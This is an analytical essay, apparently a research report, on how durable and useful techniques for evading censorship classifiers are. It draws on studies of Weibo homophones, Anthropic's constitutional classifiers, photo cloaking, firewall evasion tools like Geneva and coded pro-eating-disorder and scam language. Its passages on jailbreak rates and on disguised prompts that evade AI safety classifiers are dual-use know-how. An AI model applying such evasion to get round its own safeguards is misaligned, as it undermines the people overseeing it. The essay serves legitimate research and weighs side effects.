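Collateral blocking is the false positives that a patch adds. The Shanghai Composite Index, China's main share index, once fell by 64.89 points, which looks like the date of the Tiananmen Square massacre, 4 June 1989. Motherboard, a technology news site, reported that Weibo briefly blocked mentions of the index. A list that treats strings of digits as code for a date can't distinguish a reference to the anniversary from a stock market report, but a language model easily could.

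Developers of safety classifiers have quickly reduced unnecessary refusals. An early Anthropic prototype would have refused about 44% of the traffic on the company's chatbot. An improved version, built to block information about chemical weapons, caused about 19 more refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, an increase of 0.38 percentage points. This version added 23.7% to the cost of running the chatbot.

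In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report that their system refused 0.05% of requests in a month of real traffic. That figure includes correct refusals, so at most 0.05% of requests were wrongly refused. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the new system adds only about 1% to computing costs. Anthropic describes the fall from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop in refusals, but this overstates the improvement, because the older design refused only 0.073% of traffic when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt it for comparison.

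The new system was also harder to evade. Testers found 0.005 serious vulnerabilities per thousand attempts, compared with 0.019 for the older design. An operator can therefore improve its defences without blocking more innocent requests, which weakens any technique that relies on forcing a choice between the two.

A censor couldn't copy all of this system. It needs little extra compute because its first stage, called a probe, reads signals that the chatbot already produces while writing an answer. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. People write the posts on Weibo, so a censor would have to run a model over every post to get such signals. An intermediate version, in which a small classifier screened everything and passed about 10% to a larger one, is closer to what a censor could build. It used less than a fifth of the compute that a single classifier needed to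 check everything, but more than half of that saving came from switching to a newer classifier.

The low rates also depend on the subject. Few people ask a chatbot about chemical weapons, and the rule against helping to make them is fairly clear. Sharma and colleagues found that the increase in false positives was more noticeable for chemistry questions than for ordinary traffic. A censor's mistakes would cluster around politics, which people discuss far more often than nerve gas. A ban on "undermining ethnic unity" also has no clear boundary. A classifier enforcing such a rule would probably make many more mistakes than Anthropic's.

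Suppose that 1,000 banned posts a day use random homophones and that each patch stops all of them. Blocking every post that contains a listed homophone would also block about 20,000 innocent posts for each banned one. An LLM with a false positive rate of 1% would block about 200, and one with a rate of 0.05% would block 10. If the homophones became popular and 100,000 banned posts a day used them, these ratios would fall to 200, 2 and 0.1. Even blocking every listed homophone might then appeal to a cautious censor.

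Whether ten innocent posts are too many to lose depends on *h*. Zhu and colleagues think Weibo must have worried about false positives, since users whose harmless posts kept vanishing might switch to a competitor. That is a plausible motive for a company, but a weaker one if the law forces every competitor to delete the same posts. The value of *v* rises during a protest or before an anniversary, when officials care more about stopping a post and will tolerate more collateral blocking. A technique that relies on the censor's reluctance to lose innocent posts may therefore work for months and then fail when people most need it.

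### Properties of a durable technique

A durable technique would have to keep working after the censor knows exactly how it works. Random homophones can still get past a keyword list at that point, but not a model given a description of the method. Its users therefore need something that the description does not reveal, such as a key or knowledge of local slang.

The texts it produces would also have to look ordinary to a careful reader. The 2015 program built its homophones from common characters, so string matching couldn't easily separate them from innocent posts, but many of them meant nothing and would stand out in a sentence. "Kitchen at six, bring crumbs" looks more ordinary because people might actually write it. It also matters which innocent posts a text resembles, because a company will be more reluctant to lose messages between shops and their customers than gossip about officials.

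Innocent use would need to grow along with political use. If only dissidents write in a certain way, every new user makes the patch more worthwhile without adding to its collateral blocking. If many other people write the same way for fun or convenience, *b* rises along with *n*. The coded restaurant reviews on Google Maps show that people will invent codes for nonpolitical reasons, but popular codes conceal less. A style of writing would help if many people used it innocently and it didn't show which of them meant something else by it.

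Changing a code frequently could make up for its other weaknesses if users change it faster than the censor notices each version. But readers then have to learn each new version, and an announcement that reaches strangers also reaches the censor. People who privately agree on a schedule of changes avoid this problem, but they then depend on a shared secret.

Messages hidden with a secret key come closest to these properties, followed by local slang. Satire is probably the hardest to patch among techniques for addressing the public, but it is poorly suited to conveying practical details such as where to meet.

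## How long evasion has lasted against face recognition and network filters

Censors started using LLMs too recently for anyone to know how long techniques for evading them last. People have been evading face recognition and network filters for longer, and the results show what tends to make a technique stop working.

### Cloaked photographs

Some companies use photographs collected from the web to build face recognition systems, which they sell to police and private customers. In July 2020, academic researchers released Fawkes, a program that slightly alters photographs before people post them. People had downloaded it 500,000 times by April 2021. Other researchers released a similar tool, LowKey, in January 2021.

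Fawkes turns photographs into adversarial examples by altering them in ways people can barely see. Suppose Ana runs all her photographs through Fawkes and posts them. A company collects them, and its system learns to recognise Ana by a pattern that isn't in her face. If the police later search with an ordinary picture of her from a security camera, the picture lacks that pattern, so the system should name someone else. This is a form of data poisoning, the corruption of the examples a model learns from.

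Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, tested the tools on more than 50,000 pictures of 530 celebrities. They treated 20 of the celebrities, one at a time, as the user. Each time, they altered 70% of that person's pictures with a tool's strongest setting, added them to the system's collection, and searched with the unaltered 30%. They then averaged the results.

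The tools worked against WebFace, an older recognition model, which misidentified protected users in 55–77% of searches, compared with 8% for unprotected users. The researchers then defeated the tools in two ways.

One method was to train on the tools' output. Anybody can use Fawkes and LowKey, so the researchers ran half the celebrities' pictures through them and trained a model to treat the altered and original versions as the same face. The error rate for protected users fell to that of everyone else. They also trained a detector that found altered photographs with 99.8% precision and recall. Such a detector could expose the tools' users to the police, who might take an interest in anyone trying to hide.

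The other way was to wait for better models:

| Tool | Released | Fooled | Failed against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fawkes 0.3 | July 2020 | WebFace, the model it targeted | Every other model tested |
| Fawkes 1.0 | April 2021 | Celeb1M, the model it targeted, and several older ones | MagFace (March 2021) and an adapted version of CLIP (January 2021) |
| LowKey | January 2021 | All the standard face models, including MagFace | The adapted version of CLIP |

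Fawkes 1.0 was out of date when it appeared, since MagFace had come out a month earlier. CLIP is a general image model from OpenAI that the researchers adapted to faces. They trained none of these models to resist cloaking.

Updating Fawkes did not protect people who had already posted photographs. Celeb1M misidentified users every time when Fawkes 1.0 had altered all of their pictures, but only 6% of the time when the older version had altered half of them. Even one unaltered photograph online greatly weakened the protection.

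Radiya-Dixit and colleagues attribute this to the order in which the two sides act. Ana has to choose her alteration before she posts, and she can't change the copy that a company has collected. The company can keep that copy and try every later model on it, so her alteration has to work against all of them. Those models only have to work on alterations that already exist. Because faces change slowly, the company can also ignore her newer, better-protected pictures and rely on the old ones. The researchers conclude that better tools can't restore the lost protection, and they recommend laws against invasive face recognition instead.

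The tests used neatly cropped pictures and only one protected person at a time, which may have made recognition easier. But they counted only the system's first guess, while police might accept a list of 50 candidates.

### Rescanning stored posts

A platform's archive gives a censor the same advantage. Let *F*₀ be the classifier in use when somebody publishes a disguised post *x′*, and *F*ₜ a classifier that the censor uses at a later time *t*. The post needs to satisfy one condition to appear and a much harder one to stay up:

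$$F_0(x')=\text{allowed}\qquad\text{and}\qquad F_t(x')=\text{allowed for every later scan } t$$

If a post has an 80% chance of passing each new model, and the chances are independent, it has about a one in three chance of passing five models in a row.

Weibo's censors rescanned old posts on a small scale in 2012, when they discovered a pun and deleted weeks-old posts containing it. A language model lets censors search for meanings as well as strings. Rescanning a whole site would cost about as much as checking its posts the first time, but rescanning one dissident's last 10,000 posts would cost only $22 at DeepSeek's 2025 price, assuming 1,000 tokens per post. How often censors rescan posts with language models is unknown.

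The comparison with photographs fails in several ways. Ana's face will identify her for decades, but a call to meet at six has served its purpose by seven, and deleting it a year later doesn't undo its effect. The greater danger is to the writer, because the police can still use an old post as evidence.

Cloaking also relied on a weakness that newer face-recognition models lacked. Local slang such as "kitchen" doesn't rely on a weakness in the model, so treating each upgrade as an independent chance of exposure describes it poorly. The slang may survive every upgrade until somebody explains it to the police, and then all the old posts become readable. One careless post that calls the same place "the square" could do similar damage, as one unaltered photograph did to Ana. An encrypted message is safer in storage, provided the key stays secret and nobody breaks the encryption.

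Finally, a writer facing today's classifier acts after the censor has chosen it, and can try another wording if the first one is removed. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues note that this order favours the evader. So a post can get past the live filter but still be caught when the censor rescans it next year.

### Artists' tools and false confidence

Artists have used similar tools to stop image generators from copying their styles. In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested popular tools with millions of downloads. Simple, readily available methods badly weakened them, including upscaling, which uses software to enlarge a picture and fill in the detail. In a study with human judges, they found that people could easily bypass every tool.

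A censor could try something similar by having a language model rewrite each post in plain words before classifying it. This would probably remove odd spellings and wording that exploits quirks in the classifier. It wouldn't reveal a meaning that users had agreed on beforehand, because a plain version of "Kitchen at six, bring crumbs" would still mention only a kitchen, a time and crumbs.

Both groups of researchers warn of a false sense of security. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues point out that some people who cloak their photographs would otherwise have posted none, so the tool leaves them with less privacy than they had before.

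Even a disguise that works can lead to more detections if it encourages people to post more. If it cuts the risk of detection from 10% to 5% per post, but a writer who trusts it posts three times as often, the expected number of detections rises by half. Dissidents have more to lose than artists, and they may not find out that the technique has failed until the police arrive.

### Hiding behind useful traffic

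The Great Firewall is China's system for filtering internet traffic that crosses its border. People get round it by connecting to a proxy, a server that fetches blocked pages for them. The firewall has to distinguish these proxy connections from the foreign connections that businesses and universities need. *A Survey of Internet Censorship and its Measurement* (Wendzel, Volpert and colleagues, 2025) lists blocking the wrong traffic among the main drawbacks of censorship for the censor, along with lost reputation and the cost of equipment and staff.

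Domain fronting relied on censors' reluctance to block innocent websites. Many websites share the servers of a cloud company such as Amazon. An app such as Signal could make a connection that appeared to be for another site on those servers, and Amazon would forward it to Signal. The censor couldn't see the real destination, so blocking Signal would have meant blocking the other site too. ChinaFile's *Blocking Circumvention Technologies* calls the result "collateral freedom". Domain fronting ended in 2018 without censors needing a better filter, because Google and Amazon reconfigured their systems. Some observers attribute the change to Russian pressure.

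Censors' reluctance to block useful traffic also has limits. According to Wendzel and colleagues, several countries still shut down the internet completely at times, which stops every evasion technique that needs a connection.

### Searching for evasions automatically

Data crosses the internet in small packets. A network filter has to reconstruct each connection from these packets, often using a simplified version of the rules that ordinary computers follow. If a user's computer sends packets that the filter and the website interpret differently, the filter can lose track of the connection. Researchers used to find such differences by hand.

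Bock, Hughey and colleagues (2019), in *Geneva*, automated the search with a genetic algorithm, a program that improves candidate solutions by selection and random change:

1. The program generates 200 random strategies from four operations: copying, splitting, altering and dropping packets.
2. It tries each strategy on a real connection that the censor would normally block.
3. It keeps the more successful strategies, then combines and randomly changes them to produce the next generation.
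4. It repeats this for up to 50 generations, which takes four to eight hours.

Geneva found a working strategy in 23 of 27 runs against the Great Firewall. It failed only when the researchers heavily restricted what it could alter. Its best strategies got forbidden requests through 98% of the time, compared with about 3% without any strategy.

Individual strategies often don't last. One study found that most of the 17 strategies published in 2013 were ineffective by 2017. Bock and colleagues call a strategy extinct if it once worked but now succeeds less than 5% of the time. But when they started Geneva with extinct strategies, it could turn some into new ones that worked.

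In July 2020, China's firewall began blocking connections that used encrypted SNI, a privacy feature that hides the name of the website a user wants to visit. Bock, iyouport and colleagues reported that Geneva had found several ways around the block. The University of Maryland's *Geneva* project page also describes 11 strategies, tested across four countries, that a website can run on its visitors' behalf.

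The firewall's operators have been making repairs too. In *GFWeb*, Hoang, Dalek and colleagues (2024) tested more than a billion web addresses over 20 months and found that the firewall could now reassemble certain packets that arrived out of order. This fixed a weakness that members of the Geneva team had described in 2021, in *Even Censors Have a Backup*. The operators had also corrected some overblocking, which suggests they care about at least some innocent traffic.

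Hoang and colleagues also found that the firewall now responds to some forbidden requests by silently dropping further traffic for at least 350 seconds. A full Geneva run of 10,000 trials would take about 40 days if every trial triggered this and the trials ran one at a time. The silence could also cause the program to count a failure as a success. Hoang and colleagues suspect that the operators introduced the delay to hinder tools like Geneva, but have no direct evidence of this.

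A writer could hardly copy Geneva's method, since nobody can safely submit 10,000 banned posts to find one that works. Geneva's failed attempts led to a block of about 90 seconds, but Weibo closed some of the accounts in the homophone experiment, and a writer under a harsher regime could go to prison. The writer could search using a freely available model instead, but the results might not transfer to the censor's model. The writer's changes also have to preserve the text's meaning, while Geneva can rearrange packets in any way that still gets the request to the website.

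### Traffic that looked like nothing

Most encrypted connections begin with a recognisable exchange in which the two computers agree on how to encrypt the rest. Shadowsocks and similar tools encrypt everything from the first byte, so a filter has no fixed pattern to look for. Developers introduced this approach in 2009 and described the traffic as looking like nothing.

On 6 November 2021, users in China began reporting that the firewall had blocked their servers. Wu, Sippe and colleagues (2023), in *How the Great Firewall of China Detects and Blocks Fully Encrypted Traffic*, sent test data across the border to find out how. The firewall let through connections that looked like familiar traffic, such as those containing readable text or the opening bytes of a common protocol, and blocked much of the rest without using a description of the forbidden traffic.

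One test counted the 1s in the data. A byte has eight bits, each 0 or 1, and random data averages four 1s per byte. The opening message from Google's Chrome browser averaged only 1.56. The tools' traffic was recognisable because well-encrypted data looks random.

To estimate how much innocent traffic these rules would catch, the researchers applied them to 1.7 billion connections at an American university, without blocking anything. The rules flagged about 0.6%, or nearly 10 million connections. Because proxy traffic is rare, most connections blocked at even this rate would be innocent.

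China's operators reduced the damage in two ways. They applied the rules only to certain address ranges, mostly at data centres where people rent proxy servers, which left 98% of the tested addresses unaffected. Within those ranges, the firewall blocked only about 26% of suspicious connections, though each block also cut the user off from that server for three minutes. A proxy user who made ten connections had a 95% chance of being blocked at least once, so the operators could spare many innocent connections and still make the proxy unpleasant to use.

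In January 2022, Wu and colleagues gave developers a workaround that made the traffic qualify for one of the exemptions. Three developers had added it to their software by the next day. The researchers called it a stopgap that the censor could block fairly easily, yet it still worked in February 2023. A service in Iran that used a similar workaround went from completely blocked to 850,000 daily users.

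The blocking stopped on 15 March 2023, according to slides from a later talk by Wu and colleagues. It had begun two days before a major Communist Party meeting and ended two days after the close of the parliamentary session that re-elected Xi Jinping as president. These dates fit the idea that operators tolerate more collateral blocking at sensitive times, but don't prove it.

Researchers had shown in 2015 that such traffic could be identified by its randomness. The firewall used a similar test from 2019 to choose servers for closer inspection, but it didn't block the traffic directly until 2021. Besides a detection method, its operators evidently needed a reason to act and a way to limit the damage from blocking.

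The closest textual equivalent of random-looking traffic is a post of apparent gibberish, which contains no forbidden words. A censor who blocks gibberish does less economic harm than one who blocks random-looking traffic, because few businesses depend on gibberish.

### New filters and new routes

By the mid-2020s, many people in China were buying access from small underground businesses known as "airports". In *Understanding the "Airport" Censorship Circumvention Ecosystem in China*, Habib, Wu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,667 people who evade the firewall and found that 55% used one. The respondents came mostly from online circumvention communities, so they were probably more technically skilled than most users.

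In China, commercial proxy services known as "airports" help customers get past the national firewall. A customer connects to a server inside China, which passes the traffic to a server abroad, reportedly over leased private lines. The authorities often shut airports down, but Habib and colleagues still found 3,431 in operation. Any one airport may be short-lived, but the trade lasts because new sellers replace old ones.

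People use "airport" as a code word for proxy services on WeChat, where filters often catch "proxy" and "VPN". A keyword list can't easily block such an ordinary word, but an LLM could usually distinguish posts about flights from posts about proxies.

Censorship within China has also become less uniform. *A Wall Behind A Wall* documents a separate firewall in Henan province that was cruder than the national one but at times blocked ten times as many websites. An evasion technique that relies on national operators' reluctance to block innocent traffic may fail against provincial operators who care less about it.

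Censors can avoid the network problem by filtering on people's own devices. *Censorship Chokepoints* (Zhang and Sastry, 2025) describes a Chinese video app, YY, that checked chats against keyword lists on the user's device. When it found a match, it sent the message and both users' identities to the company. Encrypting the connection doesn't help against such a filter, because the app checks the words before they leave the device. Users would have to disguise their wording instead.

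### What made techniques last

| Technique | How long it worked | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| Photo cloaking | Less than a year | Newer face recognition models |
| Packet strategies published in 2013 | Mostly gone by 2017 | Probably changes to the firewall |
| Packet weakness published in 2021 | Three years at most after publication | A repair to the firewall |
| Domain fronting | Until 2018 | Cloud companies stopped allowing it |
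| Fully encrypted traffic | 2009 to 2021 | A rule against traffic without a familiar pattern |
| Workaround for that rule | At least 13 months | Unknown; the blocking stopped first |

These dates describe different kinds of success, so they give only a rough ranking. Still, the network tools did better than the photographs, largely because their developers could respond to each new block with an update that let users reconnect. Ana could not take back her photographs. Writers can change their wording too, but teaching thousands of people a new code takes longer than updating an app.

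Network connections also leave a censor less to re-examine than posts do, because platforms routinely store posts. However, Wendzel and colleagues describe powerful censors that could store traffic and analyse it later. Evasion therefore suits a message that matters for an evening better than an essay meant to stay online for years, though the writer of either may have to worry about a censor re-examining stored text.

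The risk of disrupting legitimate traffic protected network tools for years, but that risk depended on how precisely the censor could target its blocking. The firewall's operators were willing to use a crude rule once they could limit it to a few data centres. An LLM may let a censor target particular meanings just as narrowly.

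## Whether evasion helps people who live under censorship

The fourth premise is that evasion techniques would help people who live under censorship. The closest evidence comes from tools for evading network censorship. People in China have been able to get round the Great Firewall for years, and researchers have measured how many choose to.

### Students with free access

Chen and Yang (2018, *The Impact of Media Censorship*) recruited 1,807 students at two Beijing universities in November 2015. They set aside 331 who already used a tool to get past the firewall and randomly divided the other 1,476 into groups. They gave 963 of them a fast, reliable tool free for 18 months. For four months, they also encouraged 650 of the 963 to read foreign news, first with newsletters about blocked websites and then with four quizzes. Each quiz paid $2.50 for an answer that students could find on the front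 page of the *New York Times*'s Chinese edition.

| | Access only | Access and encouragement |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 313 | 650 |
| Activated the tool | 55% | 69% |
| Average time on the *New York Times* site after the encouragement ended | Almost none | About 3.4 minutes a week |

Students evidently read such offers, since 86% of those who won a free video-streaming account activated it within a week. Among students given only access, those who used the tool regularly spent 79 minutes a day on foreign websites, but almost none of that time on news sites. They may have read about politics on Twitter or Facebook, where encryption prevented the researchers from seeing the pages.

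Fear doesn't seem to explain the lack of interest. About 69% of students said they distrusted the central government when asked directly, and a method that concealed individual answers gave almost the same figure. Quizzes with a chance to win $2.50 were also enough to get students reading, and many carried on after the quizzes stopped. Chen and Yang conclude that students had underestimated what foreign news was worth to them. Yang told the American Economic Association that "we need to tell people where to look", but the newsletters had already done that, and students ignored them until the quizzes began.

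Reading foreign news lowered students' trust in the government by 21% and made them 64% more likely to plan on graduate school abroad, according to *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary from SCCEI, a Stanford research centre. Chen and Yang found no change in the students' plans to protest.

The news also spread little between students. When a student read foreign news and knew about a censored event, a roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to know about it too. If every contact learned at that rate and passed the news on equally well, each informed student would need about eight contacts as close as a roommate to inform one more person on average. Chen and Yang's simulations suggest that giving many more students access would barely weaken censorship, but that also encouraging all of them to read foreign news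 could inform the whole student population. They studied elite students, who may be more curious or better informed than most people.

Unlike a network tool, a disguised post can appear in the feed of someone who wasn't looking for it and has installed nothing. But that person still has to notice the disguise and work out the meaning. In Chen and Yang's study, nearly half the students who were given only access to a network tool never set it up, even though doing so took less than a minute.

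### Censorship as friction

Margaret Roberts, a political scientist who worked on the 2013 posting experiment in China, offers an explanation for this behaviour in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2017). Roberts divides censorship into fear, which threatens people with punishment; friction, which makes information take more time or money to get; and flooding, which buries a subject under other material. Roberts compares friction to a tax. People with a strong interest in the information spend the extra time or money, and everyone else reads something easier to get.

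In surveys, only 3–5% of urban residents in China reported using a virtual private network (VPN). Only half of internet users knew the firewall existed. Among those who knew they could get around it, many said they had no reason to, didn't know how, or found it too much trouble, and very few mentioned fear.

Small delays can be enough to drive people away from a service. In 2010, China began slowing Google down, letting only about a quarter of requests reach some of its services. *Fear, Friction, and Flooding* (Roberts, 2014) reports that Google's share of the Chinese search market fell from almost a quarter in 2010 to 3% in 2013. Google also faced a strong local competitor in Baidu, so the slowdown may not account for the whole fall.

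An evasion technique keeps a post where readers can find it, but adds friction by making it harder to read. The people of the town understand "Kitchen at six" without effort because they already use the word. A stranger has to decide whether decoding it is worth the effort, as with installing a VPN, and Roberts's account suggests that most will scroll past.

### The Instagram block

People make more effort to evade censorship when it suddenly takes away something they use. China blocked Instagram on 29 September 2014, during large protests in Hong Kong. Hobbs and Roberts (2018), in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, collected Instagram posts that users had tagged with a location in mainland China. The number of people posting each day in their sample fell from 6,368 to 3,376, so 53% kept posting, which they could do only by evading the firewall. One VPN app rose overnight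 from 1,229th to sixth place in China's iPhone download rankings. Hobbs and Roberts estimate that 8 to 16 million people evaded the block, though the figure depends on a guess about how many users tag their location.

Most of these people wanted to look at photographs and follow pop stars, but a VPN that opens Instagram also opens other blocked sites. About six times as many people as usual signed up for Twitter, and blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia pages, including some about Tiananmen, drew many more readers. Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect. The effect was still visible in July 2017, when the dissident Liu Xiaobo died. Among Twitter users who discussed his death in Chinese, about three times as many had joined in the week after the block as in an ordinary week before it. Since sign-ups had risen sixfold, each person who joined that week was about half as likely to discuss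 his death as someone who had joined in an ordinary week.

Hobbs and Roberts expect the effect mainly when the censorship is sudden, the blocked service has no good substitute, and people are unlikely to be punished for evading the block. A censor can avoid the first condition by blocking a service gradually, as China did with Google. It can also make evasion harder once a block is in place. VPN providers reported growing disruption within months of the Instagram block.

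An LLM classifier that suddenly stopped people from complaining to their friends might have a similar effect. It would give them a reason to learn a code or change apps. In 2017, some WeChat users reportedly switched to Telegram, a messaging service banned in China, because of a crackdown. A classifier that grew stricter over several years, and silently dropped messages as WeChat already does, would give people less reason to do either.

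### What a few extra hours are worth

Whether a post gains much by surviving longer depends on how quickly people share it. Qin, Strömberg and Wu (2024), in *Social Media and Collective Action in China*, measured the timing of 3 million retweets on Weibo. About 28% came within an hour of the original post and 75% within a day. If the share rises steadily with the logarithm of time between those two points, the share of retweets made within *t* hours is

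$$S(t)\approx 0.28+0.47\,\frac{\ln t}{\ln 24},\qquad 1\le t\le 24$$

If homophones really did triple a post's life on Weibo, from 1.3 hours to 3.9, the post would survive long enough for 48% of its potential retweets instead of 32%. That would raise its reach by only half, and the gain would be canceled if the homophones put off a third of readers.

Having 50% more readers could still matter a great deal during a protest. Qin and colleagues estimate that, because of Weibo, a protest in one city raised the probability of protests elsewhere within the next two days by 34% relative to the average. The figure for strikes was 21%. By 2013, the largest wave of protests in a single week would have reached cities with nearly 15% of China's population with Weibo, compared with about 6% if Weibo had not existed.

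The posts behind this effect reported what had caused a protest and how angry people were, and the censors often left them up. Few said where or when to meet, because the censors removed most posts that did. So protests spread without any help from evasion techniques. Such techniques could help people share times and places as well, and they would matter more if today's censors also delete the complaints that Weibo tolerated then.

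Roberts's dissertation gives some evidence that slower deletion helps a subject spread. Between 2011 and 2013, 120 Tibetans set themselves on fire in protest, and censors deleted about 80% of the posts about them. Fewer censors seem to have worked at weekends, and deaths at weekends drew more posts than deaths on weekdays, even after Roberts allowed for the person's age, whether the person was a monk, and the time since the last such protest. People may have had more time to post at weekends, but the result is consistent with another from two environmental protests in 2012. In cities where censors deleted a larger share of posts on one day, people wrote fewer new posts the next day.

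A few hours matter much less for an account of the Tiananmen massacre, which will be as true next month. The students in Beijing changed their minds over months of reading. Few people look for such an account on an ordinary day, but many more do after a disaster. Roberts cites survey evidence that VPN use rose in the days after the 2015 explosions in Tianjin. A disguised post is therefore most useful in a crisis, when readers will work to decode it and the news is urgent, but censors are also strictest then.

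### The case for giving people tools

In *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, written mainly at Oxford, Barez, Friend and colleagues (2025) make the most direct case for research of this kind. They ask machine-learning researchers to work on privacy, on explaining what AI systems do, and on "adversarial user tooling", such as software that scrambles faces on a phone and ways of disguising patterns in network traffic.

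Barez and colleagues answer the objection that citizens can't win an arms race against the state by arguing that they don't have to. Making surveillance even partly less accurate can make repression harder or cast doubt on evidence in court. Since authoritarian governments start with far more data and money, a small improvement in defence may matter a lot to an individual activist. Barez and colleagues point to the email encryption program PGP and to Tor, which hides who is visiting a website, as cheap tools that shifted power towards citizens.

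The argument is plausible, but PGP and Tor are better examples for encrypted messages than for coded posts. PGP relies on secret keys and Tor on encryption and relays, and neither depends on a classifier misreading a message. Disguising posts may also add little to the cost of censorship, because language models can read suspicious posts cheaply, unless the disguise forces people to check the classifier's work. Doubt about the evidence helps a defendant only if the court is willing to acquit.

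Barez and colleagues concede that their tools could start an arms race that makes heavier surveillance seem normal. They also acknowledge that platforms could ban the tools as malware, governments could outlaw them, and the people with the fewest resources may find them hardest to use. The tools also make individuals responsible for protecting themselves from institutions. Barez and colleagues still favour the tools because laws arrive slowly and governments often break those laws.

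### The danger to writers

Censors can delete a post, and the state can also imprison the person who wrote it. Qin and colleagues write that people who organise protests in China risk arrest and the loss of their jobs, even when the authorities grant some of their demands. According to Roberts's testimony, courts in recent years have imprisoned journalists, activists and social media users with large followings for what they said. Ordinary users rarely faced punishment for political posts.

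That was in 2017, and part of the reason may have been that nobody had time to read what ordinary people wrote, which a language model can now do. Also, a disguise that gets four posts in ten past a classifier helps those four messages get through, but it may not protect the writer, because any of the other six could still get them into trouble.

A disguise that only dissidents use can give them away even if nobody can decode it. Suppose that the police are looking for one user in 1,000, that half of these wanted users disguise their posts, and that only one in 1,000 other users does. Someone who disguises posts then has about a one in three chance of being wanted. If 10% of other users write in code for fun, the chance falls to one in 200.

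Police systems that look for unusual behaviour already exist. Barez and colleagues describe one in Xinjiang that combines data from cameras, Wi-Fi and police checkpoints and flags people as risky based on patterns in their behaviour. Roberts argues in *Censored* (2018) that because so few people use VPNs to get past the firewall, the government can more easily watch and threaten those who do.

Some evasion techniques reveal more about the writer's intent than others. Someone who writes "Kitchen at six, bring crumbs" can insist they meant it literally, but a meaningless homophone shows that the writer knew the subject was forbidden.

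### Other ways to help

AI companies could refuse to serve censors, and the people being censored wouldn't have to do anything. This would do little in China, whose internet companies build their own censorship tools. Censors elsewhere can download a model and run it on their own computers, without an account that a company could close. A company would also struggle to recognise a censor among its customers, because a policy against calls for public gatherings looks much like an ordinary platform's moderation rules.

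End-to-end encrypted messaging gives stronger protection. Only the sender's and recipient's devices can read the message, so a classifier on the company's servers cannot classify its content, however capable the classifier becomes. The protection fails if an app checks the message before encrypting it, if the police search a phone, or if someone in the group informs the authorities. Encrypted messaging works best for people who already know and trust each other, and they are also the people best able to share a code.

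Getting past the firewall lets people write openly on foreign platforms, but few people in their own country will see what they write. Hobbs and Roberts estimate that in 2014 about 160,000 people tweeted from mainland China each day, or 0.026% of its internet users, compared with 1.7% in Hong Kong. A coded post on Weibo or WeChat can reach people who don't use foreign platforms, if they understand the code.

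Coded language may therefore help most by leading people to these other tools. WeChat users already use "airport" as a word for proxy services. A reader only has to learn one word, and the writer can say everything else in plain language somewhere the classifier can't read. But the police can join the group or buy the service the same way.

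## Side effects of the research

A technique that hides a call to protest from a classifier can also hide a scam, a threat or a video that encourages self-harm. Research on such techniques could teach censors to recognise them, or provoke censors into blocking more. It could also help people who have nothing to do with censorship by showing where classifiers go wrong. The fifth premise requires these side effects to be acceptable or manageable, which depends on how likely and serious each one is, and on how much of it would happen without the research.

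### Others who evade moderation

People evaded moderation long before LLMs. When Instagram banned hashtags that promoted eating disorders, users switched to altered spellings such as "thyghgapp" for "thigh gap". Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help* (2016) summarises a study by Stevie Chancellor's team, which found that posts with the altered spellings discussed self-harm, isolation and suicidal thoughts more often than posts from the wider eating disorder community. This difference doesn't establish the headline's further claim that bans make things worse, because the people who were most unwell may also have been the most likely to adopt the new spellings.

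Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017), in *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia*, studied more than two million Instagram posts and found that the altered spellings became more common over time. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) describes a similar practice in videos, which combine respelled words with images, such as deer and fawns, that romanticise frailty. A filter that checks only the text misses these images. The codes also change quickly. For example, K-pop imagery was less connected with eating disorders before the early 2020s.

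In *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recorded what two Chinese video apps, Douyin and Kwai, recommended to accounts set up to imitate teenagers. Their classifier labelled 10,268 of 168,165 videos (6.1%) potentially harmful to teenagers, and more than half of these videos sexualised children. Of 1,755 harmful videos the researchers examined by hand, about 11% disguised their subject with irony, euphemism or a positive framing, such as "dimple art" for self-harm, and 23% hid it among irrelevant slogans, emoji or visual effects.

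Zhou and colleagues report that the apps often removed undisguised videos within a month, while disguised ones were more likely to survive. But disguise can't have made much difference on Kwai, where 96% of the harmful videos found in December 2025 were still up a month later. If those videos used disguises as often as the ones examined by hand, at least 66% had none, so Kwai removed at most 6% of the undisguised videos. By the same calculation, Douyin, where 83% survived, removed at most about a quarter of its undisguised videos. Weak enforcement was probably a bigger reason than disguise that these videos stayed up.

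Scammers also use codes. In *Victim as a Service* (2025), researchers had a language model pose as a victim and found that Nigerian scammers use the word "alaye" to identify one another and avoid wasting time on fellow fraudsters. The model replied that it didn't know the word. Many scams need no code. A friendly message to the wrong number, for example, contains nothing that needs disguising. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026), a study of scam messages that people shared on Reddit, found no highly structured subtypes among romance and wrong-number scams, so filters have little fixed wording to match.

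These people learned to evade moderation without help from censorship research. They lack a technique that keeps working after the platform understands it, and they would gain most from one. The techniques that come closest rely on a shared secret, which limits who can use them. Scammers need strangers to understand their messages, and a platform can learn whatever a stranger knows. Someone who receives a threat can also report it, whereas readers of a banned political post usually want it to stay up.

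A closed group that trades abuse material is in a much better position to evade censorship, because its members can agree on a code and none of them wants to report the others. Such groups can already use encrypted messaging, so a durable code would help them mainly on platforms where the operator can read their messages. The harm would fall on the people the group abuses, who aren't in the conversation and can't report it.

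### Safety classifiers

Safety classifiers share some weaknesses with censors' classifiers, since both are often language models that compare a text with a written policy, so research on one can be useful for the other. In *Beyond English and Evasion*, Zaghouani, Aldous and Gao (2026) compiled 1,897 Chinese prompts about self-harm and violence, drugs, fraud and political satire to test how AI models handle disguised requests, though they have not yet tested any models. The homophone experiment on Weibo, which was meant to help people evade censorship, contributed to their list of disguises. They suggest using the prompts to train safety classifiers.

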